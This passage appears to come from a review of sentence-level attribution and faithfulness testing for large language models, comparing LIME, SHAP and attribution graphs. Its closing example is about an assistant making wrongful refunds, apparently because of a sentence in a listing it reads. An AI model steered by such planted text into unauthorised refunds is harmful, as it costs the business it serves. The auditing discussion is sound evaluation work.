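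Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that attribution for models that return only text was still largely unexplored in August 2026. They adapted LIME to whole sentences and compared it with other methods on biographies that a model had written from lists of facts. LIME's top sentence was among GradientSHAP's top two only 37% of the time, and GradientSHAP's top sentence was among LIME's top two 40% of the time. LIME agreed more often with a method that deletes single sentences (76% and 63%), which makes sense because both methods delete text and measure how much less likely the original sentence becomes.

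Rezaee and colleagues also test faithfulness by changing the prompt. They run the model on the selected sentences alone, then on the prompt without them, and measure how much of the original statement each output retains. If the first output retains 80% and the second retains 30%, the gap is 50 points, and a larger gap is better. A method could get a nearly perfect gap by selecting the whole prompt, though this would explain nothing. For this test, they select every sentence with a positive score, so a method that selects more sentences may have an advantage. An assessor who compares explainers this way should make each one select the same number of sentences.

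*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a removal test like the one by Warnecke and colleagues, but replaces prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and tracks the probability of the original output. Connecting attributions in a graph improved the results by 11% on average over the versions without a graph, and did better in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets. However, a prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens is as artificial as the impossible records that SHAP can create from tables.

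Even a perfectly faithful attribution over the prompt wouldn't describe the model's internal computation, because Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs. If one model looks up an answer in memorised text and another works it out, their attributions are identical as long as their outputs match for every subset of the prompt.

Applying SHAP inside the model doesn't necessarily fix this. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. In the linear version of the test, SHAP values had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect. Their correlation with its direction was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.41 for the weights of a simple linear probe. An assessor claiming that a particular internal feature causes wrongful refunds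 therefore has to change that feature and count the refunds. To show that a sentence in a listing causes them, the assessor can delete the sentence and run the assistant repeatedly, without looking inside the model.
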